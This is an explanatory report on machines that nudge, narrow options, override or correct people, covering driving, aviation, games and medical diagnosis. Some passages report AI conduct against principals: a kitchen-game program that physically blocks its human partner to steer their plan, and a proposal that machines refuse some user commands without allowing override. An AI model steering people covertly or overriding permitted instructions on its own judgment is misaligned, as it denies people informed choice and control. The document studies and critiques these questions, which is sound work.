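Thirty points were worth one cent, so the calculated selection earned players less than half a cent more per game than the random one. People may examine a default pension fund more carefully than a default basket, but higher stakes do not guarantee a good choice, since people also choose dominated health plans. A bigger difference from ordinary life is that the screen showed every player the same prize values. To calculate a nudge for a real choice, a machine must first estimate those values for the person,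 and an error in that estimate will lead it to highlight the wrong facts.

The way options are presented also affects an AI agent that chooses for a person. In the same game, GPT-4o and several other models from 2025 or earlier took the default every time the game offered it. All the models that Cherep and colleagues tested accepted an early suggestion more often than the human players did, at rates of 62 to 99 percent compared with 37 percent.

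### Nudges for long efforts

Some goals require the same unpleasant choice many times. A patient with an injured shoulder may have to exercise for weeks before it improves. Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, calculate when a machine should encourage such a person, and how. In the simplest version of their model, each session brings the patient one step closer to recovery, and the value of carrying on is:

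V = gγ^k − b(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

Here k is the number of sessions left, g is the value of recovery and b is the burden of a session. The patience factor γ is the weight a patient gives to the next session's burden and benefits relative to today's. Suppose five sessions remain, recovery is worth 10, each session has a burden of 1 and quitting is worth 0. A patient with a γ of 0.9 values carrying on at about 1.8 and will continue. A patient with a γ of 0.5 values it at about −1.6 and will quit. With only two sessions left, the second patient would value carrying on at 1 and would continue without encouragement.

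The machine can try to raise γ temporarily, for example by asking the patient to imagine life with a healthy shoulder. It can also make a session less burdensome by offering a badge or a payment for it. In one of the researchers' examples, the best plan for a very impatient person with light exercises is to reduce the burden early on and not intervene near the end. If the exercises are very unpleasant, the best plan is to intervene only at the last step, because earlier encouragement would use resources without changing anything.

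These calculations use simulated patients, so they show that the timing of a nudge matters in theory, but not how well the plan would work on real patients. In the model, recovery is also assumed to be the goal, and the patient's impatience or dislike of exercise is the fault to correct. A patient who had thought it over and decided that treating the shoulder wasn't worth the trouble would behave the same way, so the machine would encourage them to exercise too.

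### Narrowing the menu

A person can ignore a warning, a recommendation or a nudge, but cannot choose an option that a machine has removed. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues built a system that removes the options it scores lowest and lets the person choose among the rest. They tested it in a game about fighting a forest fire.

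The system gives every available action a score q between 0 and 1. The menu always includes the action with the highest score. It also includes any other action a that satisfies:

q(a) + W ≥ q(best) − ε

The number ε controls how much freedom the person has, and W is a small random bonus, usually around 0.01. Suppose four actions score 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.10, ignoring the bonus. If ε is 0, the menu contains only the top action, so the machine has in effect decided. If ε is 0.1, the menu contains every action that scores at least 0.80, which means the top two. At 0.3 it contains three, and at 1 it contains all four. For a given ε, the menu is longer when more actions score close to the best one.

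The best value of ε depends on how good people are at the task compared with the machine, so the researchers had to find it by trial. The random bonus makes this easier. Without it, a tiny increase in ε could suddenly add the action that scored 0.85 to every menu. The bonus makes that action appear gradually more often as ε approaches 0.05, and the researchers prove that the average result also changes smoothly. A poor result at one setting is therefore evidence against nearby settings.

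Their search method splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the middle of each half. It discards any part that does clearly worse than the best one, splits what remains in half again, and tests the new pieces with more games. This found a good setting with fewer games than testing a hundred evenly spaced values would have needed.

The 1,600 participants played ten games each. Every game showed a forest of 100 squares, some of them on fire. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out, and fire could spread from the others to neighbouring squares. A burning square left alone burned out after three steps. The aim was to finish with as many healthy squares as possible. The system greyed out the burning squares that were not on the menu.

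At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, participants scored 29.65 percent better than people who played with a full menu and 2.31 percent better than the machine playing alone. The score counted the squares that caught fire, so the first figure means that roughly 30 percent fewer squares burned.

Most of the improvement over unaided players came from bringing people up to the level of the machine, which was already far better than they were. But people using the menu also did better than the machine alone, probably because the menu prevented their large mistakes and left them the close decisions, where the machine's scores are least reliable. This extra gain was only 2.31 percent, and the researchers chose the best setting using the same games they used to measure the gain, which can exaggerate a small advantage.

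In principle, the best setting can never do worse on average than the person or the machine alone, because the settings range from a full menu, which leaves everything to the person, to a menu of one, which leaves everything to the machine. But to find the best setting, the researchers collected 400 games for each value of ε they tried. Collecting that much data is easy with a short online game and much harder with medical treatments or career choices. They also used one setting for every player and situation, and suggest that adapting it to the situation could improve the results.

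If a system's score leaves out something that matters to a person, the system does more harm by limiting the person's options than by recommending one. Suppose it scores routes only by average travel time. The driver due in court can ignore its recommendation of a fast route and take the reliable one, but can't choose the reliable route if the system has left it off the menu. This problem could not arise in the fire game, because everyone wanted to save the forest and the score measured exactly that.

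### Changing the surroundings

A machine can also change someone's behaviour without presenting a choice. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) gave an early demonstration in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where a person and a program each control a cook in a shared kitchen. The cooks put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. The program could only move around the kitchen, pick things up and put them down; it could not speak to its partner.

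The researchers wanted the program to learn from recordings, because experimenting on people can be unsafe and human errors are hard to simulate realistically. They recorded 25 long games between pairs of people, none of whom demonstrated the influence the program was supposed to learn. In one recording, a player might drop a plate on the counter after changing their mind. In another, a player might abandon a task to pick up a nearby plate. The program could combine the two and learn that leaving a plate near its partner would get the partner to serve the soup.

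This kind of learning is called offline reinforcement learning. The program uses only recorded games to estimate how much reward each action will eventually lead to, and gives less weight to its estimates for actions that nobody in the recordings tried. The researchers could change the goal afterwards by recalculating the rewards in the recordings. One new task doubled the reward for soups that the human partner delivered, and another doubled it for soups that contained only tomatoes.

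The researchers compared their program with three others: one that imitated all the recorded play, one that imitated only the best recordings, and one that had practised in a simulator with other programs. Ten people played 30 games with each program in each kitchen, and the researchers' program earned more than each of the others. One game included a sequence that appeared nowhere in the recordings. The program put a plate next to its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup, and the partner dropped an onion and went to serve the soup that was ready.

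A second experiment was designed to change the partner's plan for the rest of the game rather than a single action. The program used the last few moments of play to estimate that plan. Soups made only of tomatoes again earned double, so the program stood in the way when its partner headed for the onions. Once the partner switched to tomatoes, the program stepped aside and returned to its own work. It earned more than programs that didn't estimate the partner's plan, including one that was given the same recent history.

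The program probably earned more with human partners because it changed what they did, not because it was better at cooking. When the researchers paired all the programs with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and could not be influenced, the programs earned roughly the same. The researchers also point out that pairs earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence of influence, because people improve with practice and pairs can't deliver any soup until the first one has cooked.

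The partners in this game made mistakes mostly because they lacked information. Someone who treats all soups as equally valuable has no reason to avoid onions. Telling the partner that tomato soup earned double might have worked at least as well as blocking the path, and it would have let the partner consider the reason and disagree with it. Steering people through their surroundings has a clearer advantage when there is no time to explain, or when a person knows what to do but keeps getting distracted.

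Hong and colleagues call influence over people a "double-edged sword". A program that lacks knowledge of what people value can push them toward a worse result while its own measure of success goes up, and they cite recommendation systems that waste people's time and feed political polarization. They consider making such programs account for their own uncertainty a crucial next step. The program in the kitchen did not account for uncertainty, and it would have stood in front of the onions even if the customers had preferred onion soup.

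## What has happened when machines acted in a person's place?

In an override, the machine itself brakes the car or flies the aircraft. This differs from a program that blocks the way to the onions, because its partner can still walk around it. Engineers have built many overrides for emergencies that last only a few seconds, when a warning may come too late to help.

### Automatic emergency braking

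An automatic emergency braking system monitors the road ahead with a camera, radar or both, and brakes when it calculates that a collision is close. Most cars warn the driver first, and in many the driver can cancel the braking by steering away or pressing the accelerator.

The machine's main advantage is that it reacts almost instantly. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary one at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and can slow by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 15²/(2 × 8), or about 14 metres, to stop. A driver who takes one second to react will travel another 15 metres first, so must notice the danger from at least 29 metres away. The machine can start braking as late as just over 14 metres away, when a driver who has not yet reacted can no longer stop in time.

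The best recent figures come from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American road safety regulator. The study combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

| Equipment | Type of crash | Change in all crashes | Change in crashes with moderate or worse injuries |
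|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | −49.1% | −55.3% |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | −8.5% | −7.9% |
| Lane-departure warning only | Running off the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Lane-departure warning and steering correction | Running off the road | −5.3% | −9.2% |

Emergency braking also reduced fatal or serious rear-end crashes by 41.8 percent. It seems to be improving, since it reduced all rear-end crashes by 45.5 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6 percent in those from 2021 to 2023.

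Police reports do not show how far each car had travelled, so the researchers compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. If cars without the system hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with the system do so only 51 times, the reduction is 49 percent. This method would exaggerate the benefit if needless braking caused more cars to be hit from behind, although PARTS cites comparisons based on distance driven that support the method.

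The researchers also knew only whether a car had the system, not whether it was switched on. Every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so the 49 percent includes crashes that drivers avoided by responding to the warning. The lane systems allow a rough comparison between warning drivers and acting for them. The lane warning alone had no clear effect, but drivers may have switched it off more often than the systems that acted.

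Automatic emergency brakes sometimes activate when nothing is in the way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints, including six alleged crashes (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). In a later investigation of 295,125 other Hondas, NHTSA counted 475 reports made to it or to Honda, with three alleged crashes, eight injuries and no deaths. Many drivers probably never report needless braking, so we can't tell from these figures how often it happens.

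In 2024, NHTSA gave carmakers until September 2029 to meet a national standard for emergency braking. Lawsuits and a freeze by the Trump administration have left it unclear when the rule will take effect and in what form (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

### When should the machine brake?

Let q be the probability of a crash if the machine does not brake, H the harm that braking would avert, and F the harm of braking needlessly. On average, braking is better if:

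qH > (1 − q)F

This is the same as q > F/(F + H). If H is 100 and F is 5, the machine should brake when q is above 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. If q is 10 percent, it would brake needlessly nine times out of ten but would still be right to brake, because on average it would avert 10 units of harm and cause 4.5.

Even a good sensor can leave q low, because emergencies are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 moments is a real emergency, and the sensor raises an alarm in 99 percent of emergencies and in 1 in 1,000 harmless moments. Only about 9 percent of its alarms are real, but that is still enough to justify braking. If the sensor gave a false alarm in 1 in 100 harmless moments, only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real, and the machine should not brake.

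A second sensor of this worse kind would help a great deal if the two made errors independently, because about half of the alarms that both raised would be real. The benefit disappears if the same glare or dirt causes errors in both.

The harm of needless braking also varies. With a lorry close behind, F might be 50 instead of 5, which raises the threshold for braking to 33 percent. A machine that cannot detect traffic behind the car would brake when it should not.

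Drivers sometimes have information that the machine lacks. Suppose the better sensor raises an alarm about a van, so q is 9 percent, but the driver sees that the van is about to turn off the road and presses the accelerator. If drivers do this in half of all harmless cases but in only one in twenty real emergencies, q falls to about 1 percent and the machine should release the brakes. But if frightened drivers also press the accelerator by mistake in half of all real emergencies, q stays at 9 percent and the machine should keep braking. As with orders to a self-driving car, the right response depends on how often people make mistakes.

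The rule compares braking now with never braking, but the machine can often wait. At a q of 10 percent, braking now averts 5.5 units of harm on average, after subtracting the harm of needless stops. If the machine can wait until it is certain and still stop in time, it averts the full 10 units on average, because it never brakes needlessly. In practice it will seldom be certain, but waiting gives the van time to turn off and the driver time to brake.

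### Why the fighter jet waits

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working plane into the ground because they have fainted in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16 to such crashes. Because a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, the US Air Force has fitted many F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) that takes over the controls.

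The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape manoeuvre, and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. When the path comes too close to the ground, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times heavier. The pilot can override it.

Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a rescue in May 2016. A trainee pilot fainted during a turn. By the time he woke to hear his instructor repeating "recover", the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had begun to roll his aircraft upright. He then pulled up himself.

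Auto GCAS is designed first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot's mission, and third to prevent crashes, according to Suplisson's *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (2015). To do no harm, the system must avoid steering the aircraft into the ground. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that it must also avoid injuring the pilot or damaging the aircraft's structure. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to building open-source versions, says that such a system should switch itself off if it cannot verify its sensor readings.

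The second priority matters because pilots who find the system annoying may turn it off. If acting earlier raised the share of crashes the system prevents while switched on from 95 to 99 percent, but led one pilot in ten to switch it off, it would prevent only about 89 percent of crashes across all pilots (0.9 × 99).

In 1997, test pilots helped determine how long Auto GCAS should wait before acting. They triggered its escape manoeuvre themselves at lower and lower altitudes, as long as they felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety after each attempt. Suplisson reports that a recovery stopped seeming premature when only 1.5 seconds remained in which the manoeuvre could still clear the ground. Auto GCAS therefore acts only after that point, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. If the aircraft is still diving, the pilot is probably unaware of the danger or unable to respond, and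 the system can infer this without measuring the pilot's heart rate.

That figure applies only to the F-16, and other aircraft would need their own tests. Transport planes climb too slowly to clear every mountain by pulling up, so a system for them would have the harder task of choosing whether to climb straight ahead, turn left or turn right.

Air Force researchers surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots about the system over three years. Lyons (2021) reports in *Trust Research in AFRL* that in the first year, trust was moderate at best and some units flew with the system off. By the third year, trust was very high, helped by a widely watched video of a student's rescue and by display markings that made the system more predictable. Only 77 pilots answered the survey in the third year, down from 142 in the first, so part of the increase could come from a change in who answered.

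In tests that ended in 2010, the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division said it had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel would install it in its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

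Calling an event a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That is easy to accept if the pilot had fainted, but harder to establish if the pilot was distracted and might have looked up in time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner a system called MCAS, which lowered the nose if it pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, which can make the wings lose lift. The system acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the nose's angle to the air, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

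On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor gave a false high reading on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

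The pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they released the switch if the reading was still high. A separate pair of switches cut power to the motor that MCAS used. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had the same problem, used those switches and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the next crew had to work out what was happening while other alarms sounded. The Ethiopian crew cut the power but then could not raise the nose enough by turning a wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

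The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS without simulating the sensor fault that could cause it, so the pilots in those tests did not face the other alarms the fault would set off. Boeing had expected pilots to respond quickly and correctly, but the real crews faced a much more complex problem under severe stress and time pressure.

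The braking rule helps show why one sensor was too few. Needless braking usually does little harm, but repeatedly pushing an airliner's nose down near the ground can be as deadly as the stall the system is meant to prevent. If the harm of a needless intervention (F) equals the harm of a missed one (H), the system should act only when the probability that the danger is real (q) is above 50 percent. After a single alarm from a sensor as good as the better one in the braking example, q would be only 9 percent.

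American regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose points too high, and its effect is limited so that the pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column.

### The collision over Überlingen

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that helps pilots avoid other aircraft. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes two levels of message. The first warns pilots that another aircraft is close. If the danger grows, the second tells them what to do, such as climb or descend, but the pilots still fly the aircraft. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

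On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was working at two stations, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Russian crew received an instruction to climb from TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system, and the cargo crew received one to descend. The Russian crew kept following the controller, and the cargo crew followed TCAS. The planes collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

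The planes would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller. TCAS instructed one plane to climb and the other to descend. The controller told the Russian plane to descend and gave the cargo plane no order to change height, so it would have stayed level. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed the crews to do, and TCAS had no input from the controller.

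German investigators found that the rules on how crews should use TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots should follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's. It could resolve the conflict by settling in advance which instruction takes priority, without letting TCAS fly the aircraft.

### What the successful overrides have in common

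Emergency brakes and Auto GCAS serve goals that people agree on. They act only on a specific danger, wait until the person has little time left to respond, and let the person cancel. A navigation system that switched a driver to route B could be wrong about the driver's goal, would act on an ordinary difference in travel time rather than a danger, and would usually have plenty of time to ask first.

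MCAS shows that these features have to work in practice. Its goal was uncontroversial and Boeing intended the trigger to be narrow, but one faulty sensor could set it off. The pilots could cancel it for only five seconds unless they knew which other switches to use. The comparison rests on a few well-known cases rather than a trial of different designs, so it can't show how much each feature contributes.

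People do not always cancel a machine's intervention when they can. On 20 December 2025, a small passenger plane in Colorado suddenly lost cabin pressure, and its Garmin emergency system took over and landed it. According to AIN (2026), an aviation magazine, this was the first time the system had activated in service. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, but chose to leave the system on. Unlike the unconscious F-16 trainee, they could judge whether it should continue.

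### When a machine refuses a command

A machine can also override someone by refusing a command. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always obeys would be less useful and possibly unsafe. They propose that machines should check whether a command is possible, safe, legally and ethically acceptable, and efficient. A machine that refuses should justify its decision, and the user should be able to overrule some objections.

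| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | There is no food in the house for a sandwich | No |
| Danger to the user | A surgeon orders a medical robot to take a risky approach | Yes |
| Danger to other people or the surroundings | An industrial robot would endanger nearby workers | No |
| Danger to the machine | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road | In an emergency |
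| The task breaks a legal, ethical or social norm | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn | Yes |
| The task is an inefficient use of the machine | Another robot is already due to clean up a spill | In an emergency |

To overrule the machine's objection, the user would have to show they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the objection is legal or ethical, the machine and the user would also discuss it first. This could work when someone asks for a sandwich or a U-turn, but a pilot with 1.5 seconds left cannot debate with an autopilot. For such emergencies, designers have to decide in advance who makes the final decision and give that person a control that works immediately.

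The proposal is inconsistent about danger to the user. In one example, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to go at a green light, but a driver is about to run a red light. Slavkovik and colleagues first argue that the owner should not be able to force the robot to go, but later argue that users should be able to overrule objections about their own safety. One way to reconcile the two positions is to ask whether the person knows about the danger. The surgeon does and may have good reasons to accept it, but the owner can't see the car.

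The rule for ethical objections is harder to defend. Slavkovik and colleagues do not let users overrule an objection about danger to nearby workers, partly because the workers cannot consent to the risk. But in another of their examples, an assistant refuses to send fraudulent emails because it would be immoral. Under their table, the user could overrule that refusal, even though the people who receive the emails have not consented either. If the user accepts liability, a court may find it easier to punish them, but only after the emails have been sent.

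## What does being corrected do to skill, attention and responsibility?

An F-16 pilot may go a whole career without the aircraft taking over, but a radiologist who works with AI may get its assessment of every scan and have to decide each time whether to accept it. Even if the assessment is usually right, the radiologist may follow it when it is wrong, ignore it when it is right, get worse at reading scans alone, or take the blame for an error that began with the machine. Much of the research on these problems comes from medicine, where experts can often judge afterwards which diagnosis was correct.

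### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues measured it by showing 27 radiologists mammograms from 40 cases, each with an AI's suggested rating. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

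The overall harm depends on how often the advice is wrong. With wrong suggestions in 30 percent of cases, as in this experiment, the very experienced radiologists would be right about 71 percent of the time. With wrong suggestions in only 2 percent of cases, the same radiologists would be right almost 82 percent of the time.

Training people to be sceptical does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent did. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning,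 compared with 84.9 percent for the others, and after adjustment the gap was 14 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

### Time pressure, stress and explanations

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether people check advice less carefully when they are rushed. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate to help them. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

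The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but about 7 percent of the time it led an expert to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further toward the AI's estimate, but it did not make these reversals more common.

Researchers often measure how far people move with a number called the weight of advice:

w = (F − I)/(A − I)

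Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A pathologist who starts at 40 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent has a w of 0.5, which is a sensible compromise if the two estimates are independent and about equally good. In earlier research, people moved only about 30 percent of the way toward the advice on average. In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts nearly as much as their own did, and that its influence was greater under time pressure. Relying more on the AI when rushed can be reasonable, since a hurried estimate is less reliable. The AI also reduced the harm that time pressure did to accuracy.

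Other experiments have found that people rely on machines less when time is short, so the effect of time pressure probably depends on the task. It may also depend on whether people have time before or after they see the machine's advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which is about ambulance crews, cites evidence that people follow AI more if they have had little time to look at the problem before seeing its advice, and follow it less blindly if they have enough time afterwards.

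Few researchers have put people under acute stress and then offered them advice. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, Mcguire and Bernkopf used the Trier Social Stress Test, the speech and arithmetic task described earlier. Participants then learned patterns with help from two AI partners, one much more reliable than the other. Stress affected whether people relied on the better partner, though a cash incentive had a stronger effect. Participants took longer to reject advice than to accept it, and stressed participants playing for money were the slowest to decide. These results don't fit the idea that stress simply makes people accept whatever a machine recommends.

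Explaining an AI's answer may not help people catch its mistakes, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online answered questions about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions led both groups into more errors, whether the AI gave only an answer, explained its reasoning or highlighted parts of the text. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no explanation or highlighting, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the online participants about 76 percent. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), different styles of explanation changed people's reliance on the AI but not their accuracy. Participants were better at telling good predictions from bad ones when they saw no explanation.

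Warning people about doubtful advice has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training were given six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These were based on the average of ratings from three other AI models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

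A system can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians on cases where the AI was inaccurate. The clinicians were right 63 percent of the time on their own, 53 percent when they saw the AI's prediction and 62 percent when the system withheld it. However, withholding predictions led them to miss more conditions that were present, which can be the more dangerous kind of error.

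### Ignoring good advice

People also ignore advice from machines that are more accurate than they are. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. Judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, whereas seeing the patient's clinical history did.

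The radiologists moved toward the AI's estimates but gave them too little weight. They also treated those estimates as independent of their own, although both were based partly on the same X-ray.

To see how these errors interact, suppose that 10 percent of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a patch that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. This raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31 percent. The AI also reports evidence that multiplies the odds by four. What the radiologist should conclude depends on the source of that evidence:

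| What the AI detected | Correct probability | Radiologist who makes both errors |
|---|---|---|
| The same patch | 31% | 47% |
| A separate sign of pneumonia | 64% | 47% |

The 47 percent comes from a formula of the kind that Agarwal and colleagues use:

new odds = prior odds × own evidence × (AI's evidence)^b

A person with a b of 1 gives the AI full weight, and a person with a lower b gives it too little. With a b of 0.5, the AI's factor of four shrinks to two, so the odds become 8 to 9. At those odds, the radiologist is too worried if the AI has only detected the same patch, and not worried enough if it has found something new. Telling this radiologist to trust the AI more would correct the second error but make the first worse.

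Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone could not make AI assistance harmful, but that ignoring the overlap could. In the experiment, the radiologists did better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. The researchers therefore recommend giving most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate.

Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggests another solution in an interview by Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. Developers could train an AI to focus on information people are not already using, so that its advice overlaps less with their own opinion. Moehring also describes an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95 percent chance of being true, but their main error was overestimating how good their own information was.

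An experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people underuse AI recommendations given in words, as they do numerical estimates. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult diagnoses and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. People may underuse AI advice partly because they want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that just approving the machine's answer feels wrong to them, even when it would give the best results.

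The same doctor can therefore both over-rely on AI and underuse it. A doctor who could tell when the AI was wrong would avoid both errors, but making doctors generally more trusting or more suspicious reduces one error while increasing the other.

### Alerts in busy clinics

Alerts give clinicians advice they haven't asked for, often while they are doing something else. If most alerts are unimportant, clinicians may start dismissing them all, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose a doctor gets 50 alerts a day, two of them important, and each takes a minute to check. Dismissing them all saves 50 minutes and most dismissals do no harm, so the habit is easy to acquire, but it puts at risk the patients whom the two important alerts concern.

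An alert that clinicians notice may still fail to help. Wilson, Martin and colleagues, in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021), tested alerts for a sudden loss of kidney function in a randomized trial at six American hospitals. Among 6,030 patients, 21.3 percent of those in the alert group got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9 percent of the others, according to an NHS summary. The alerts changed care slightly. Physician's Weekly reports that doctors ordered more tests and recorded the condition more often.

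At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 percent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6 percent of the others. A difference in one part of a trial can arise by chance, and nobody has found the cause. Perry Wilson, the lead researcher, wondered whether doctors had given too much intravenous fluid or become distracted, as Medical Xpress reported in *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). Even so, the deaths are a reason to test an alert on patients before installing it everywhere.

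Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tried to design a better alert for its clinicians. Most are clinical officers, who have three years of training and often no senior colleague to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that Penda's earlier reminders followed fixed rules and could not account for the variety of patients. The new system, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the notes as the clinician types them and gives a red alert when something may be seriously wrong. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

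OpenAI, which makes the model, worked with Penda on the first large study and reported that clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomized trial that measured whether patients recovered. The trial randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to AI Consult, while 51 others worked without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0 percent).

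The two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent interval runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. These results make a large benefit for patients unlikely, but a small one is still possible. So few treatments failed in either group that a small benefit would be hard to detect.

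Expert reviewers more often rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. But they judged these from the clinicians' notes, which were also more complete in the AI group, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping rather than better care.

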